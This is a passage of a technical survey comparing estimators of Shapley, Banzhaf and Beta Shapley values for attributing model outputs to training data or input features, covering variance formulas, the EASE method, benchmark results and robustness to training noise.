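Nobody can use this law as it stands, because it requires the residual of every coalition in advance. A practical version gives all coalitions of the same size the same probability. If r_s is the root mean square residual at size s, the best probability for that size satisfies

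q_s ∝ r_s √(m_(s−1)²/s + m_s²/(n−s)).

This is Neyman allocation with r_s in place of the standard deviation. When r_s is the same at every size, it reduces to the sampling distribution of OFA-S and Regression MSR, so that distribution is a sensible starting point when we know nothing about the residuals.

In the four-player game with the additive surrogate 0.209 + 0.169s, the best probabilities for sizes 0 to 4 are 0.26, 0.11, 0.39, 0.08 and 0.17. They reduce the variance for the Banzhaf value from 0.0204 under the uniform distribution to 0.0103. Some of this reduction can be achieved with fewer evaluations, because 42% of the draws are of the empty and full coalitions, and a program needs to evaluate each of those only once.

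Choosing the surrogate h and the law together, with the best law for each h, gives a bound on R(h) that contains absolute residuals instead of squared ones. The joint problem therefore resembles a fit by least absolute errors, apart from the term φ_i(U − h)². In the four-player game, the best additive surrogate for this joint problem is 0.25 + 0.15s. It is exact at sizes 1 and 3, where the law puts no draws, and the variance is 0.0063.

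### EASE: learning the law and the surrogate

EASE, the efficiency-aware surrogate-adjusted estimator, makes this joint choice from data. It needs utilities to choose the law, and a law to collect the utilities, so it works in two stages:

1. Spend 20% of the evaluations on a pilot sample, drawn from the starting law above.
2. Use the pilot to estimate the total leading variance for any candidate law and surrogate, with importance weights to correct for the law that the pilot came from.
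3. Fit the surrogate with the law held fixed, then update the law with the surrogate held fixed. Do this three times.
4. Draw the remaining coalitions from the learned law.
5. Split the sample into two folds, fit a new surrogate on each, and use it to correct the other, as in Regression MSR.

The published code also includes the pilot observations in the final folds, weighting each according to the distribution it was drawn from, so that they contribute to the estimate without adding bias.

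Each half of step 3 is a convex problem if the set of surrogates is convex, and neither half can increase the estimated variance. The joint problem is not convex, so the alternation can stop at a pair that is not the best. Even the four-player game has a second local minimum, at 0.4 + 0.1s, with a variance of 0.0066.

EASE offers two surrogates. EASE-FO has a constant, one coefficient per player, and the terms log(1+s) and (s/n)². EASE-SP has a separate coefficient for every player at every size, about 40,000 for 200 players, which makes it far more flexible, but it needs many more evaluations to fit well. In the EASE paper's experiments, EASE-SP fell behind EASE-FO as the number of players increased on a fixed budget.

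When EASE fits the surrogate, it weights each squared residual by the sum over players of ρ_i(S)²/q(S)². Under Regression MSR's sampling law, this weight is the same for every coalition, so the two methods fit the surrogate in much the same way, and EASE's gain must come mainly from changing the law. The size of that change depends on the task. When the players were 50 US states, each supplying training data for a model of personal income, the learned law differed by 46% of its total probability from one that makes every coalition size equally likely. The difference was less than 7% on three tasks of explaining random forest predictions, because the residuals were similar in magnitude across coalition sizes.

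If the pilot residuals at some size happen to be close to zero, the learned law gives that size almost no further draws. As a safeguard, the program mixes the learned law with the starting law, but gives the starting law a share of only 10⁻⁸. If the surrogate had a real error at that size, the second stage would rarely sample it, and any draw that did would have an enormous weight. As with weighted sampling lift, a share of 10% would be safer and lose little efficiency.

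### Pairs and sequential choices

The shared formula treats each evaluation as a separate draw, so it doesn't describe sampling lift, which always evaluates S and S ∪ {i} together. With a surrogate, the variance of one pair is

Var(Δ_U − Δ_h),

where Δ_U and Δ_h are player i's marginal contributions to S under U and under h.

An additive surrogate gives player i the same marginal contribution to every coalition, so subtracting it leaves the variance of sampling lift unchanged. In the four-player game, that variance is 0.0106 per pair for the Banzhaf value, with or without the additive fit that reduced the variance of sampling single coalitions 64-fold. A surrogate has to capture interactions to reduce the variance of sampling lift. The best quadratic in s lowers it to 0.0011 per pair. Each pair takes two evaluations and is used for only one player, so the variance for all four players is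 0.0088 per evaluation. This is still six times the 0.0014 for single coalitions with the best quadratic.

Sampling in pairs also allows a choice of weights. With single draws, the estimate is unbiased for every utility only if the weight is ρ_i(S)/q(S). With complement pairs, S can appear in the sample because the sampler drew either S or Sᶜ, and the weight can be divided between these two cases in many ways. The best choice is ρ_i(S)/[q(S) + q(Sᶜ)] in both cases, whatever the surrogate. Designs that share pairs of the form S and S ∪ {i} among several players have no such simple solution, because changing one weight forces changes in others.

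*ShaplEIG* instead uses all earlier results to choose each coalition. It models U as a Gaussian process, a random function in which coalitions that differ by fewer players have more similar utilities. Each player has a separate parameter for how much its presence matters. The model gives a probability distribution for the Shapley values, and the method next evaluates the coalition expected to narrow this distribution most. Unlike sampling by coalition size alone, this rule can favor coalitions that contain particular players.

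*ShaplEIG* refits the model after every evaluation, which adds computing time. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) cuts this overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. It evaluates complement pairs, models only half their difference, [U(S) − U(Sᶜ)]/2, which is the only part of U that affects the Shapley value, and refits only occasionally. Rundel and colleagues report that, at equal total time, its average errors are lower than those of non-adaptive methods, including Regression MSR, when each evaluation takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough.

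Both methods return the Shapley values of the fitted model, with no correction. Picking the most informative coalition, rather than sampling one, leaves no probability for an inverse-probability correction to divide by. A program could use its last few hundred evaluations on random coalitions and correct the model's scores with their residuals. That would make the estimate unbiased, but if the model is already accurate, the noise in the correction could easily exceed the error it removes.

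## Measured error of the estimators at equal cost

The table compares the estimators introduced so far. Its fifth column shows how the number of evaluations proven sufficient grows, for bounded utilities with ε and δ fixed. The last column shows the order of growth of how many numbers a program must store.

| Estimator | Values it can target | Evaluations per update | Players updated | Evaluations proven sufficient | Memory |
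|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling lift | All | 2 | 1 | n² log n | n |
| WSL | All, from one run | 2 | 1 | n² log n for Shapley, n^2.5 log n for Banzhaf | n² |
| weightedSHAP | All, from one run | 2 | 1 | n³ log n | n² |
| Permutation sampling | Shapley, others by reweighting | About 1 | 1 | n² log n for Shapley | n |
| MSR | Weighted Banzhaf | 1 | n | n log n | n |
| ARM | All | 1 | Members or non-members | n log n for Shapley | n |
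| SHAP-IQ | All | 1 | n | n log n for Shapley | n |
| Complement pairs, by size | Shapley | 2 | n | Unknown | n² |
| OFA-A | All, from one run | 1 | n | n log n for Beta with α, β ≥ 1; n^1.5 log n for weighted Banzhaf | n² |
| OFA-S | All, one per run | 1 | n | n log n for both families | n² |
| GELS | All | 1 | Members | n log n for Banzhaf, n (log n)³ for Shapley | n |
| AME | Semi-values with finite v | 1 | n | k log n with k non-zero scores | n² |
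| Leverage SHAP, Kernel Banzhaf | Shapley, Banzhaf | 1 | n | n log n, relative to the fit | n² |
| Adalina | Semi-values | 1 | n | n for Beta with α, β ≥ 1 and weighted Banzhaf | n |
| Regression MSR | All | 1 | n | n, relative to the surrogate's error | The whole sample |
| EASE | All | 1 | n | Leading error term only | The whole sample |

These counts don't show which estimator will have the lowest error, because some proofs bound the absolute error, others bound it relative to how well a function fits U, and the orders of growth leave out constants. Benchmarks measure the error by running each estimator with the same number of evaluations and comparing its output with exact scores.

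### Games with known scores

Exact scores are available if the game is small enough to evaluate every coalition, if U is a tree model, or if U has a convenient formula. Many tests with more players use a formula called a sum-of-unanimity game. It consists of groups of players G_1, …, G_d with coefficients c_1, …, c_d, and U(S) is the sum of the coefficients of all groups that lie entirely inside S. A player in group G_j, which has g_j members, adds c_j exactly when the other g_j − 1 members are already present. With inclusion probability w, this happens with probability w^(g_j−1), so for any semi-value

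φ_i = Σ c_j E[w^(g_j−1)],

where the sum runs over the groups that contain i. For the Shapley value the expectation is 1/g_j, so the members of a group share its coefficient equally.

| Test | Players | Utility | Evaluations per player | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Yu, training data | 24 | Loss of small classifiers, three datasets | Up to 20,000 | 30 |
| Li and Yu, synthetic | 64, 128, 256 | Sum of n² unanimity terms | Up to 2,000 | 30 |
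| Witter and colleagues | Eight datasets, some with over 30 features | Predictions of neural networks or random forests | 10 to 640 | At least 10 |
| *First-Order Efficiency*, synthetic | 40, 80, 160 | Unanimity terms with a chosen share of small groups | Up to 4,000 at n = 40 | 10 |
| *First-Order Efficiency*, real tasks | 16 to 101 | Two data and four feature attribution tasks | Up to 200 | 20 seeds or 30 instances |

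In an earlier paper on least squares, Li and Yu also used 24 training points and 30 seeds, with four datasets. They measured the ranking of the points as well as the error.

Li and Yu summarize each error curve by the area under the convergence curve (AUCC), as does *First-Order Efficiency*. The AUCC is the average of ‖φ̂ − φ‖/‖φ‖ over evenly spaced checkpoints. If the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of evaluations, the AUCC over 100 checkpoints is 1.86 times the final error. An estimator with half the AUCC of another then needs a quarter as many evaluations to reach the same error. The AUCC does not show whether two error curves cross.

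Witter and colleagues instead report the squared relative error at fixed budgets. Squaring enlarges the ratio between two errors, so a 390-fold difference in squared error is about a 20-fold difference in unsquared error.

### Weighted sampling lift against its variance formula

Witter and colleagues tabulate WSL's error for twelve rules, which allows a direct check of its variance formula. They gave each estimator 40n evaluations, or 20 draws per player for WSL, to explain the predictions of a random forest on datasets with 30 to 101 features.

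Suppose a feature adds the same amount c to every coalition. A weighted draw then equals n m_s c and has variance c²(n Σ m_s² − 1). The total squared error of the scores, divided by the squared length of the score vector, should therefore be (n Σ m_s² − 1)/20.

| Rule | n Σ m_s² | Predicted error | Measured mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1 | 0 | 0.0064 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 1.20 | 0.010 | 0.0145 |
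| Beta(4, 4) | 1.63 | 0.032 | 0.034 |
| Beta(8, 8) | 2.28 | 0.064 | 0.067 |
| Beta(1, 2) | 1.33 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 2.29 | 0.064 | 0.074 |
| Beta(1, 8) | 4.27 | 0.163 | 0.188 |
| Banzhaf | 3.1 to 5.7 | 0.11 to 0.23 | 0.155 |

The prediction has no fitted parameters, yet for the Beta rules other than Shapley the measured errors exceed it by only 5% to 45%. Real contributions vary somewhat between coalitions, so the error for the Shapley value isn't zero. For the other rules, most of the error comes from the importance weights.

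Sampling lift also has an error of 0.0064 for the Shapley value. If contributions vary about as much under the other rules, its error would stay near 0.006. WSL's squared error would then be about 12 times that of sampling lift for Beta(1, 4) and 24 times for the Banzhaf value. For Beta(1, 4), this would reverse the result of the four-player game, where contributions shrank as coalitions grew and offset the rising weights. In the random forests, contributions seem to depend little on coalition size, so they do not offset the weights. Beta(4, 1) has the same n Σ m_s² as Beta(1, 4), so its predicted error is also 0.064.

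A small change to WSL would remove most of this error. Dividing the sum of the weighted contributions by the sum of their importance weights, instead of by the number of draws, gives exactly c if every contribution is c. The change also adds a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The weightedSHAP estimator, which averages within each size, is also exact in that case once it has sampled every size. Its measured error for Beta(1, 4) was 0.0205. One full walk takes about 2n evaluations per player, so with 30 or more features the budget of 40 per player was too small to complete one.

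For weighted Banzhaf values with an additive U, the formulas also predict a squared error for ARM of about 0.05 times the squared length of the vector of scores after 40n evaluations, twice that of MSR, whatever the inclusion probability. Witter and colleagues measured between 0.048 and 0.051 for the five inclusion probabilities from 0.5 to 0.9, so the predictions of these forests are evidently close to additive in the features.

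### Why the ranking changes between training data and features

Estimators that reuse samples without a good surrogate do worst on near-additive utilities. The next table gives Witter and colleagues' mean errors for the same forests at 40n evaluations.

| Estimator | Shapley | Beta(1, 4) | Banzhaf | Mean of 12 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree MSR | 0.00009 | 0.0003 | 0.00006 | 0.00015 |
| Linear MSR | 0.0003 | 0.0017 | 0.00015 | 0.0008 |
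| weightedSHAP | 0.0027 | 0.0205 | 0.078 | 0.060 |
| WSL | 0.0064 | 0.074 | 0.155 | 0.125 |
| ARM | 0.154 | 0.127 | 0.051 | 0.083 |
| GELS | 0.254 | 0.143 | 0.114 | 0.124 |
| OFA | 0.060 | 0.472 | 0.053 | 0.455 |

For the Shapley value, WSL had about a ninth of OFA's error and a fortieth of GELS's. On training data, Li and Yu found instead that OFA-A did better than WSL, SHAP-IQ, weightedSHAP and reweighted permutation sampling, with a lower overall AUCC for all 18 rules they tried. In their earlier tests, GELS was among the fastest of the estimators that work for every rule.

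The break-even condition explains how both results can be right. With 24 players, MSR has lower variance than sampling lift for the Banzhaf value if the correlation between the utility with a player and without it is below 0.958. Adding one image to a dozen can change a small network unpredictably, which lowers this correlation. Revealing one more feature to a forest usually changes its prediction by a similar amount each time, which favours sampling lift, because it averages differences, over MSR, which averages the two utilities separately. The number of players also matters, but MSR still did worse on the forests even though they had more players than the training sets.

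A few very large errors inflate OFA's mean error. For Beta(1, 2), the mean was 0.818 but the median was 0.069. For a weighted Banzhaf value with inclusion probability 0.9, the mean was 1.66 and the median was 0.11. Empty groups are a likely cause, since OFA leaves their averages at zero.

Unbiased KernelSHAP differs from simSHAP, another estimator of the Shapley value, only in subtracting U(∅) from each utility. Li and Yu found that this subtraction made convergence significantly faster. When both estimators use complement pairs, the constant cancels and they return the same scores as GELS-Shapley. Pairing also greatly improved AME but made no noticeable difference to sampling lift or WSL.

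### How much surrogates gain

Averaged over the twelve rules, Tree MSR's error was 390 times lower than that of weightedSHAP, the best earlier method in the table. Most of this gain comes from removing the additive part of U. Linear MSR alone had 70 times less error than weightedSHAP, and trees reduced the error by a further factor of 5.5. If sampling lift's error is near 0.006 for every rule, as the Shapley result suggests, Tree MSR's error is about 40 times lower.

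Witter and colleagues also report a 243-fold reduction on smaller datasets, where U is the output of a neural network. This suggests that the advantage of boosted trees does not depend on the utility itself being a forest.

For the Shapley value there are stronger competitors. Over all eight datasets, the mean errors at 40n evaluations were:

| Estimator | Mean squared relative error |
|---|---|
| Tree MSR | 0.00014 |
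| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 |
| Linear MSR | 0.00054 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 |
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 |

Leverage SHAP's average error across the datasets was 3.4 times Tree MSR's, but the ratio differed widely between datasets. It was 279 on NHANES, a health survey, and 31 on the Adult income data, while on the Real Estate data Leverage SHAP had the lower error. The Bike Sharing dataset alone contributes more than half of each method's average error, so the averages mainly reflect performance on that dataset.

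Trees need enough coalitions to learn from, and at small budgets Tree MSR does worse than KernelSHAP. ProxySPEX, a related method, also fits boosted trees but keeps only their most influential interaction terms and makes no correction. It did better than KernelSHAP with up to 5n evaluations and worse with more. So trees can be useful even at very small budgets, though perhaps not in the form that Regression MSR uses. At large budgets the trees keep improving, while an additive function's fit soon stops improving.

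### Gains and losses from adapting the sampling law

*First-Order Efficiency* isolates the benefit of EASE's learned sampling law by giving EASE the same class of surrogate as each competitor. The test is a 40-player sum-of-unanimity game with 820 terms, one for each player and each pair, and another 1,600 terms for random groups of 3 to 40 players. A parameter η sets the share of the total coefficient variance from single players and pairs.

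At η = 0.25, EASE estimated the Shapley value with lower error than additive Regression MSR, OFA and PolySHAP (KernelSHAP with added pairwise terms) at every budget. Its advantage over Regression MSR shrank as η rose to 0.75, probably because a better surrogate leaves less residual variation, so the choice of sampling law has less effect on the error.

Against a wider set of estimators, including sampling lift and WSL, the two versions of EASE had the two lowest AUCCs for the Shapley value, Beta(4, 1) and Beta(1, 4). They didn't always do best for weighted Banzhaf values, which put nearly all their weight on a narrow band of sizes, so moving draws from one size to another probably helps less.

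On the six real tasks, EASE-FO had the lowest error over most of the budget range. Its gains were clearest in scoring patches of an image and in scoring US states as sources of training data. On the three tasks with random forests, Regression MSR's error was close to EASE-FO's. *First-Order Efficiency* breaks down the running time for three tasks. Evaluating the utility took most of the time in all three, so the extra work of choosing a law mattered little.

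In Li and Yu's tests, OFA-S was faster than OFA-A and beat every other estimator on training data, but it lost its lead for some rules on the synthetic games. A likely reason is that a large group in these games affects U only in coalitions that contain all its members. The spread of utilities can therefore differ greatly between small and large coalitions, while the OFA-S law treats every size as equally variable. Li and Yu note that exact scores for these games need only n² evaluations, but this doesn't explain the loss, because an estimator can't use that shortcut without knowing which groups have coefficients.

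### Limits of small, synthetic and deterministic tests

With 24 players, a long run evaluates many coalitions repeatedly. In 480,000 evaluations, OFA-A draws a pair of training points about 34,000 times, but there are only 276 distinct pairs, so it draws each one about 123 times on average. A program that saved its results would evaluate each pair only once. Counting every draw as a new evaluation therefore overstates the computation needed by methods that often draw very small or very large coalitions. Such repeats are much rarer with 200 players, so the ranking at n = 24 may not hold there.

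The utilities in these small games can also be coarse. Li and Yu's earlier tests measured accuracy on only 24 held-out examples, so every marginal contribution was a multiple of 1/24, or about 0.042. They repeated the tests with cross-entropy loss, which changes smoothly.

Synthetic games can have many players, but their difficulty depends on the rule. In a sum-of-unanimity game, each member of a 20-player group receives the following share of its coefficient.

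| Rule | Share for each member of a 20-player group |
|---|---|
| Beta(1, 4) | 0.17 |
| Shapley | 0.05 |
| Beta(4, 1) | 0.0001 |
| Banzhaf | 0.000002 |

A game with many large groups is therefore a hard test for Beta(1, 4), but for the Banzhaf value it behaves almost like a game of small groups. Suppose the random groups in the EASE test are equally likely to have any size from 3 to 40. At η = 0.25, single players and pairs then account for a quarter of the coefficient variance but 91% of the expected variance of U over uniformly drawn coalitions. The matched comparisons also use one fixed game for each η, so their ten runs show how much the estimates vary between samples of coalitions, but not how much they vary between games.

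Exact scores were infeasible to compute for the tasks with 50 states, so *First-Order Efficiency* used an OFA run with 4,000n evaluations as the reference. If OFA's squared error falls in proportion to 1/M, the reference has a twentieth of the error that OFA has at 200n. An estimator with 100 times less squared error than OFA at that budget would then appear less than 20 times better.

Li and Yu fixed the random seed in every training run, so their measurements exclude training noise. For the Banzhaf value, independent noise in each evaluation adds n times as much variance to sampling lift as to MSR, so tests with fixed seeds can understate the benefit of sample reuse. Witter and colleagues added noise in separate experiments and found that Tree MSR was particularly resistant to it.

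Relative error can also be a poor guide to rankings. If 200 scores have a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.001, adding 0.001 to all of them gives a squared relative error of 0.5 without changing their order. If the mean is the same but the standard deviation is only 0.0001, independent errors of about 0.0001 can scramble the order while the squared relative error stays near 0.01. Li and Yu measured both error and rank correlation for the Banzhaf value. GELS had a larger error than MSR but ranked the training points as well, and sometimes better.

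## Choosing the weights for training data and input features

The variances so far assume a fixed function U, but a neural network trained twice on the same coalition can reach two different accuracies. An estimated score therefore has error both from drawing too few coalitions and from noise in U. The weights affect both errors and also determine what the score measures, so weights that give very stable scores can still be a poor choice for finding mislabelled data.

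### Noise from retraining

Suppose every evaluation returns U(S) plus an independent error with mean zero and variance τ². A sampling lift draw subtracts one evaluation from another, so its variance grows by 2τ² whatever the weights. WSL multiplies the same difference by n m_s and draws each size with probability 1/n, so its variance grows by

2τ² × (1/n) Σ n² m_s² = 2τ² n Σ m_s².

Even an exact computation contains noise if it trains one model per coalition. Each coalition of size s without player i enters the score with weight p_s and brings two errors, which gives a variance of

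2τ² Σ C(n−1, s) p_s² = 2τ² Σ m_s² / C(n−1, s).

The weights sum to 1 over 2^(n−1) coalitions, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. The Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, therefore has the least noise of all probabilistic values when computed exactly.

| Rule, four-player game | Exact score | One sampling lift draw | One WSL draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 0.25τ² | 2τ² | 2.50τ² |
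| Shapley | 0.33τ² | 2τ² | 2.00τ² |
| Beta(4, 1) | 0.72τ² | 2τ² | 3.38τ² |
| Leave-one-out | 2.00τ² | 2τ² | 8.00τ² |

With 200 players, the noise in an exact score has a standard deviation of about 10^−30 τ for the Banzhaf value, 0.010τ for the Shapley value, 0.028τ for Beta(4, 1), 0.105τ for Beta(16, 1) and 1.41τ for leave-one-out. About half the noise variance in the Shapley and Beta scores comes from errors in U(∅) and U(N), which shift every score equally and so don't change the ranking.

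Nobody with 200 players gets near the Banzhaf figure, because it averages the errors of 2^200 trained models. If a sampling lift program saves and reuses its results, the noise variance after T draws is

2τ² [1/T + (1 − 1/T) Σ m_s² / C(n−1, s)].

For the Shapley value, the 1/T term is larger until T reaches about 20,000 draws per player. Up to that point, the two rules have nearly the same noise under sampling lift.

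In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia consider averaging several training runs for each coalition but reject this because it takes too much computation. Averaging also gives scores with higher variance than using the same computation to train on new coalitions. If sampling lift trains each pair of coalitions k times, and K is the total number of trained pairs, counting repeats, the variance of a score is (kσ² + 2τ²)/K, which is smallest at k = 1.

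Sample reuse makes far more difference than the choice between these two rules. For the Banzhaf value with n players, MSR's noise variance after M evaluations is 4τ²/M, which is 1/n of sampling lift's. With 200 players and τ = 0.005, reducing the noise part of the standard error to 0.0001 takes 10,000 evaluations with MSR and two million with sampling lift.

Liu and colleagues tested this by adding independent Gaussian noise to every evaluation in a feature attribution task. Sampling lift did worst at every noise level, although it had beaten MSR on the same datasets without noise. Kernel Banzhaf was the most accurate at low noise, and MSR matched it at high noise. This is consistent with the formulas, in which regression removes the other players' additive effects but has the same noise term as MSR, 4τ²/M. Sampling lift does worse than MSR under noise because it uses each pair of evaluations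 for only one player. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that it suffers because it subtracts two noisy numbers, but MSR also subtracts two noisy averages.

### Kwon and Zou's case for small coalitions

To compare arguments about weights, it helps to look at the difference between two players' scores. For players i and j, let g_t be the average of U(T ∪ {i}) − U(T ∪ {j}) over coalitions T of size t that leave out both. The formula from the section on least squares then becomes

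φ_i − φ_j = Σ Q_t g_t, with Q_t = C(n−2, t)(p_t + p_(t+1)).

The numbers Q_t are never negative and sum to 1, so if the gap g_t is positive at every size, every probabilistic value ranks i above j. Changing the weights can reorder two players only if their gap changes sign as coalitions grow. OFA's stored averages can show which pairs have such a sign change, since A_i(s) − A_j(s) has the same sign as g_(s−1).

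In *Beta Shapley*, Kwon and Zou argue that the informative gaps are at small coalition sizes. They fix one training example, draw the other n−1 at random from a population, and analyze how much the example's mean marginal contribution at size s varies between datasets. For sizes that grow more slowly than √n, and under a condition they could check only empirically, this variance is close to (s+1)²ζ/n, where ζ is the variance of the example's expected contribution given one other member of the coalition. Since contributions usually shrink as coalitions grow, Kwon and Zou expect the signal-to-noise ratio to fall.

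The theorem doesn't prove that the ratio of the mean contribution to its standard deviation falls as s grows, because ζ also depends on s and can shrink quickly. Suppose an example's contribution is 1/(s+1) times a number that depends on the average quality of the other members. The mean and standard deviation then both shrink in proportion to 1/(s+1), so their ratio stays constant even though the variance formula still holds.

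Their simulations are better evidence. With 500 examples from a generalised linear model, the ratio generally fell as coalitions grew, for both regression and classification. In another test, they flipped 10% of the labels in sets of 200 examples. Mislabelled examples made clearly lower marginal contributions than clean ones to small coalitions, but on all four datasets shown, the confidence bands of the two groups overlapped once coalitions had about 150 members.

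### The safety margin of the Banzhaf value

Wang and Jia start from noise in U and ask how large it must be to reverse a ranking. They consider only pairs of players whose gap is at least some g > 0 at every size. The safety margin is the length of the shortest vector of errors, with one entry for each of the 2^n utilities, that can reverse the order of such a pair. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it equals

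g / √(2 Σ Q_t² / C(n−2, t)).

The denominator is the standard deviation of the difference between two exact scores under independent noise with τ = 1. The worst-case argument and the independent-noise argument therefore rank the rules in the same order, and the Banzhaf value comes first in both. In the four-player game the margin is 1.41g for Banzhaf, 1.34g for Shapley, 1.02g for Beta(4, 1) and 0.71g for leave-one-out. With 200 players it is about 4 × 10^29 g for Banzhaf and 99g for Shapley. (Wang and Jia print margins √2 times larger for each rule. For leave-one-out, moving each of two utilities by g/2 is enough to create a tie, and the length of that change is g/√2.)

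The Banzhaf margin is enormous, but it often doesn't cover training noise. Independent errors with standard deviation τ in all 2^n utilities have a Euclidean norm of about 2^(n/2) τ, so the margin covers them only if τ is below 0.35g. Training noise is often larger than the gap between two individual examples. The ranking may well stay the same anyway because random errors mostly cancel, but the margin doesn't guarantee it.

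The restriction to pairs with a gap of at least g at every size matters more. These pairs have the same true order under every choice of weights, so the margin can't be used to decide which order is right when the rules disagree. The margin also doesn't reflect the advantage a rule gains by concentrating on sizes where the gap is large. In Kwon and Zou's data, the gap between clean and mislabelled examples nearly vanished at large sizes, so g would be close to zero for most of the pairs that matter.

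### Noise that changes with coalition size

Li and Yu showed in 2023 that the best rule depends on the structure of the noise. In their model, each player has two random numbers, one that applies when the player is absent and one when the player is present. The error in U(S) is the product of the n numbers that apply to S. If the two numbers have variances v₀ and v₁ and covariance c, with c below both variances, the most robust semi-value is the weighted Banzhaf value with inclusion probability

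w* = (v₀ − c) / (v₀ + v₁ − 2c).

The "most robust" value here is the one whose vector of scores has the smallest worst-case entropy, which amounts to the smallest determinant of the vector's covariance matrix. When v₀ = v₁, this is the Banzhaf value. When c = 0, the formula weights each coalition in inverse proportion to its noise variance.

Their criterion considers only the noise. Adding the gap gives a simple rule that connects all three arguments. Suppose the noise is independent across coalitions and has variance τ_t² at size t+1. The difference between two exact scores is then largest relative to its noise when

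p_t + p_(t+1) is proportional to g_t / τ_t²,

as long as the gaps are not negative. If each additional player multiplies the gap by r and the noise variance by v, this gives the weighted Banzhaf value with w = r/(r+v). Equal gaps and equal noise give w = 1/2, as Wang and Jia's margin does. Equal gaps with changing noise give Li and Yu's formula for c = 0. Shrinking gaps lower w, in the direction of Kwon and Zou's argument.

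But they hardly lower it. If the gap halves with every 20 additional players, r is 0.966 and w is 0.49. Reaching w = 0.05 would take a gap that shrinks 19-fold with each additional player. There are so many coalitions of medium size that their average contains almost no noise, which makes up for a small gap. This argument for Banzhaf only holds for exact scores, which nobody can compute for large n, so in practice people sample. With sampling lift, every draw has the same noise variance, 2τ², whatever the coalition's size, so if training noise is the main source of error, it is best to draw the sizes with the largest gaps. For mislabelled data these are the small sizes.

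Li and Yu checked their formula on games with ten training examples, where they could estimate the noise of every coalition. It gave w* = 0.53 for both the iris and phoneme datasets, and the weighted Banzhaf values with that weight had the most consistent rankings and the lowest variance. Their noise model can't hold for large datasets unless v₀ and v₁ are nearly equal. With c = 0, w* = 0.25 would require each additional example to triple the noise variance, which is implausible over 1,000 examples. Yet in tests with 1,000 or 2,000 examples, the w of the most consistent weighted Banzhaf value ranged from 0 to 0.85 across datasets. Li and Yu acknowledge that noise in these tests is more complicated than their model assumes.

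A rule can also give highly consistent rankings without being the best at finding wrong labels. On the bioresponse data, w = 0 gave a rank correlation of 0.997 between runs with different training seeds, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones. But this rule scores an example only by how well a model does when trained on that example alone, and the best rule for finding wrong labels in the same data had w = 0.05.

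### Finding mislabelled training data

Kwon and Zou compared eight scoring methods on 15 classification datasets with logistic regression. They flipped 10% of the labels, split the scores into two clusters, and flagged every example whose score was below the lower cluster centre. They measured detection by the F1-score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples that are flagged. In a second task, they trained a model on 25% of the data, choosing examples with probability proportional to their positive scores.

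| Rule | F1-score for wrong labels | Accuracy with 25% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Coalitions of size 1 only | 0.442 | 0.750 |
| Beta(16, 1) | 0.458 | 0.757 |
| Beta(4, 1) | 0.451 | 0.757 |
| Shapley | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 0.259 | 0.612 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.178 | 0.564 |

These are averages over the 15 datasets, with 50 repetitions for each. Random selection gave an accuracy of 0.722 in the second task, so rules that favour large coalitions were worse than using no scores. Using only coalitions of size 1 also lowered accuracy somewhat, because models often fail to train on so few examples. Beta(16, 1) has more sampling variance under WSL than the Shapley value when contributions vary little with size, so the table may understate the advantage of Beta(16, 1).

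The best rule depended on the task. Beta(16, 1) was best when Kwon and Zou built a training set from scratch by adding the highest-scoring examples first. When they removed the lowest-scoring examples from the full dataset, the Shapley value did slightly better than the others. The first few removals change a large coalition, so contributions to large coalitions matter more for this task.

They also looked for real errors in the CIFAR100 test images, using the ten pairs of classes that people confuse most. Beta(16, 1) had the highest average F1-score of the data valuation methods, at only 0.225. On the three pairs with the most errors, it scored 0.307, compared with 0.273 for a specialised method based on the model's uncertainty.

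In their first experiment with neural networks, Wang and Jia scored 20 CIFAR10 images in five runs that differed only in the training seed. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. The estimators probably explain much of this difference, because for the same number of evaluations, a Shapley estimate from random orders has n/2 times as much noise variance as an MSR estimate of the Banzhaf value.

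Wang and Jia's results for detecting mislabeled examples are weaker than their stability results. They flipped 10% of the labels and flagged the examples with the lowest 10% of scores, so random flagging would have an F1-score of about 0.10. On the nine datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples, the average F1-score was 0.39 for Banzhaf and 0.44 for Shapley. On the four larger ones, it was 0.19 for Banzhaf and 0.13 for Shapley. Banzhaf's advantage on the larger datasets is consistent with the idea that sample reuse caused it. Wang and Jia describe Banzhaf as the best overall, but it had the highest score on only six of the 13 datasets. When the scores set how often each example appeared in training, Banzhaf was best or tied for best on 11 of the 13.

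The larger tests omitted the Beta Shapley values because of numerical instability. This instability is avoidable, since the ratio between successive size weights can be computed without beta functions, and Li and Yu computed the same Beta Shapley rules for 2,000 examples.

Li and Yu gave every rule 400,000 evaluations, on 20 datasets that mostly had 1,000 examples. Each family had its own estimator, and with independent training noise these would leave very different amounts of noise in a score:

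| Rule | Estimator | Noise variance in one score |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | MSR | 0.00001τ² |
| Weighted Banzhaf, w = 0.05 | MSR | 0.00005τ² |
| Shapley | Permutation sampling | 0.005τ² |
| Beta(16, 1) | WSL | 0.08τ² |

The Banzhaf value's consistent rankings are therefore poor evidence about its weights. The comparison between Beta(16, 1) and Shapley is more informative, because Beta(16, 1) gave more consistent rankings on all 20 datasets even though its estimates had about 16 times the noise variance. The most likely reason is that examples differ more in what they add to small coalitions.

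Comparing different weighted Banzhaf values is fairer still, because MSR is the estimator for every w strictly between 0 and 1. Li and Yu flipped 20% of the labels and flagged the examples with the lowest 20% of scores. The best w was 0.05 on 13 of the 20 datasets and at most 0.15 on 17. With 1,000 examples, coalitions at w = 0.05 contain about 50 examples on average, close to the average of 59 for Beta(16, 1). However, a small w increases MSR's noise variance, which is τ²/(w(1−w)M), so the standard deviation at w = 0.05 is 2.3 times that at w = 1/2. For the smaller coalitions to be worthwhile, the gap between the scores of clean and mislabelled examples must have grown by more than this factor.

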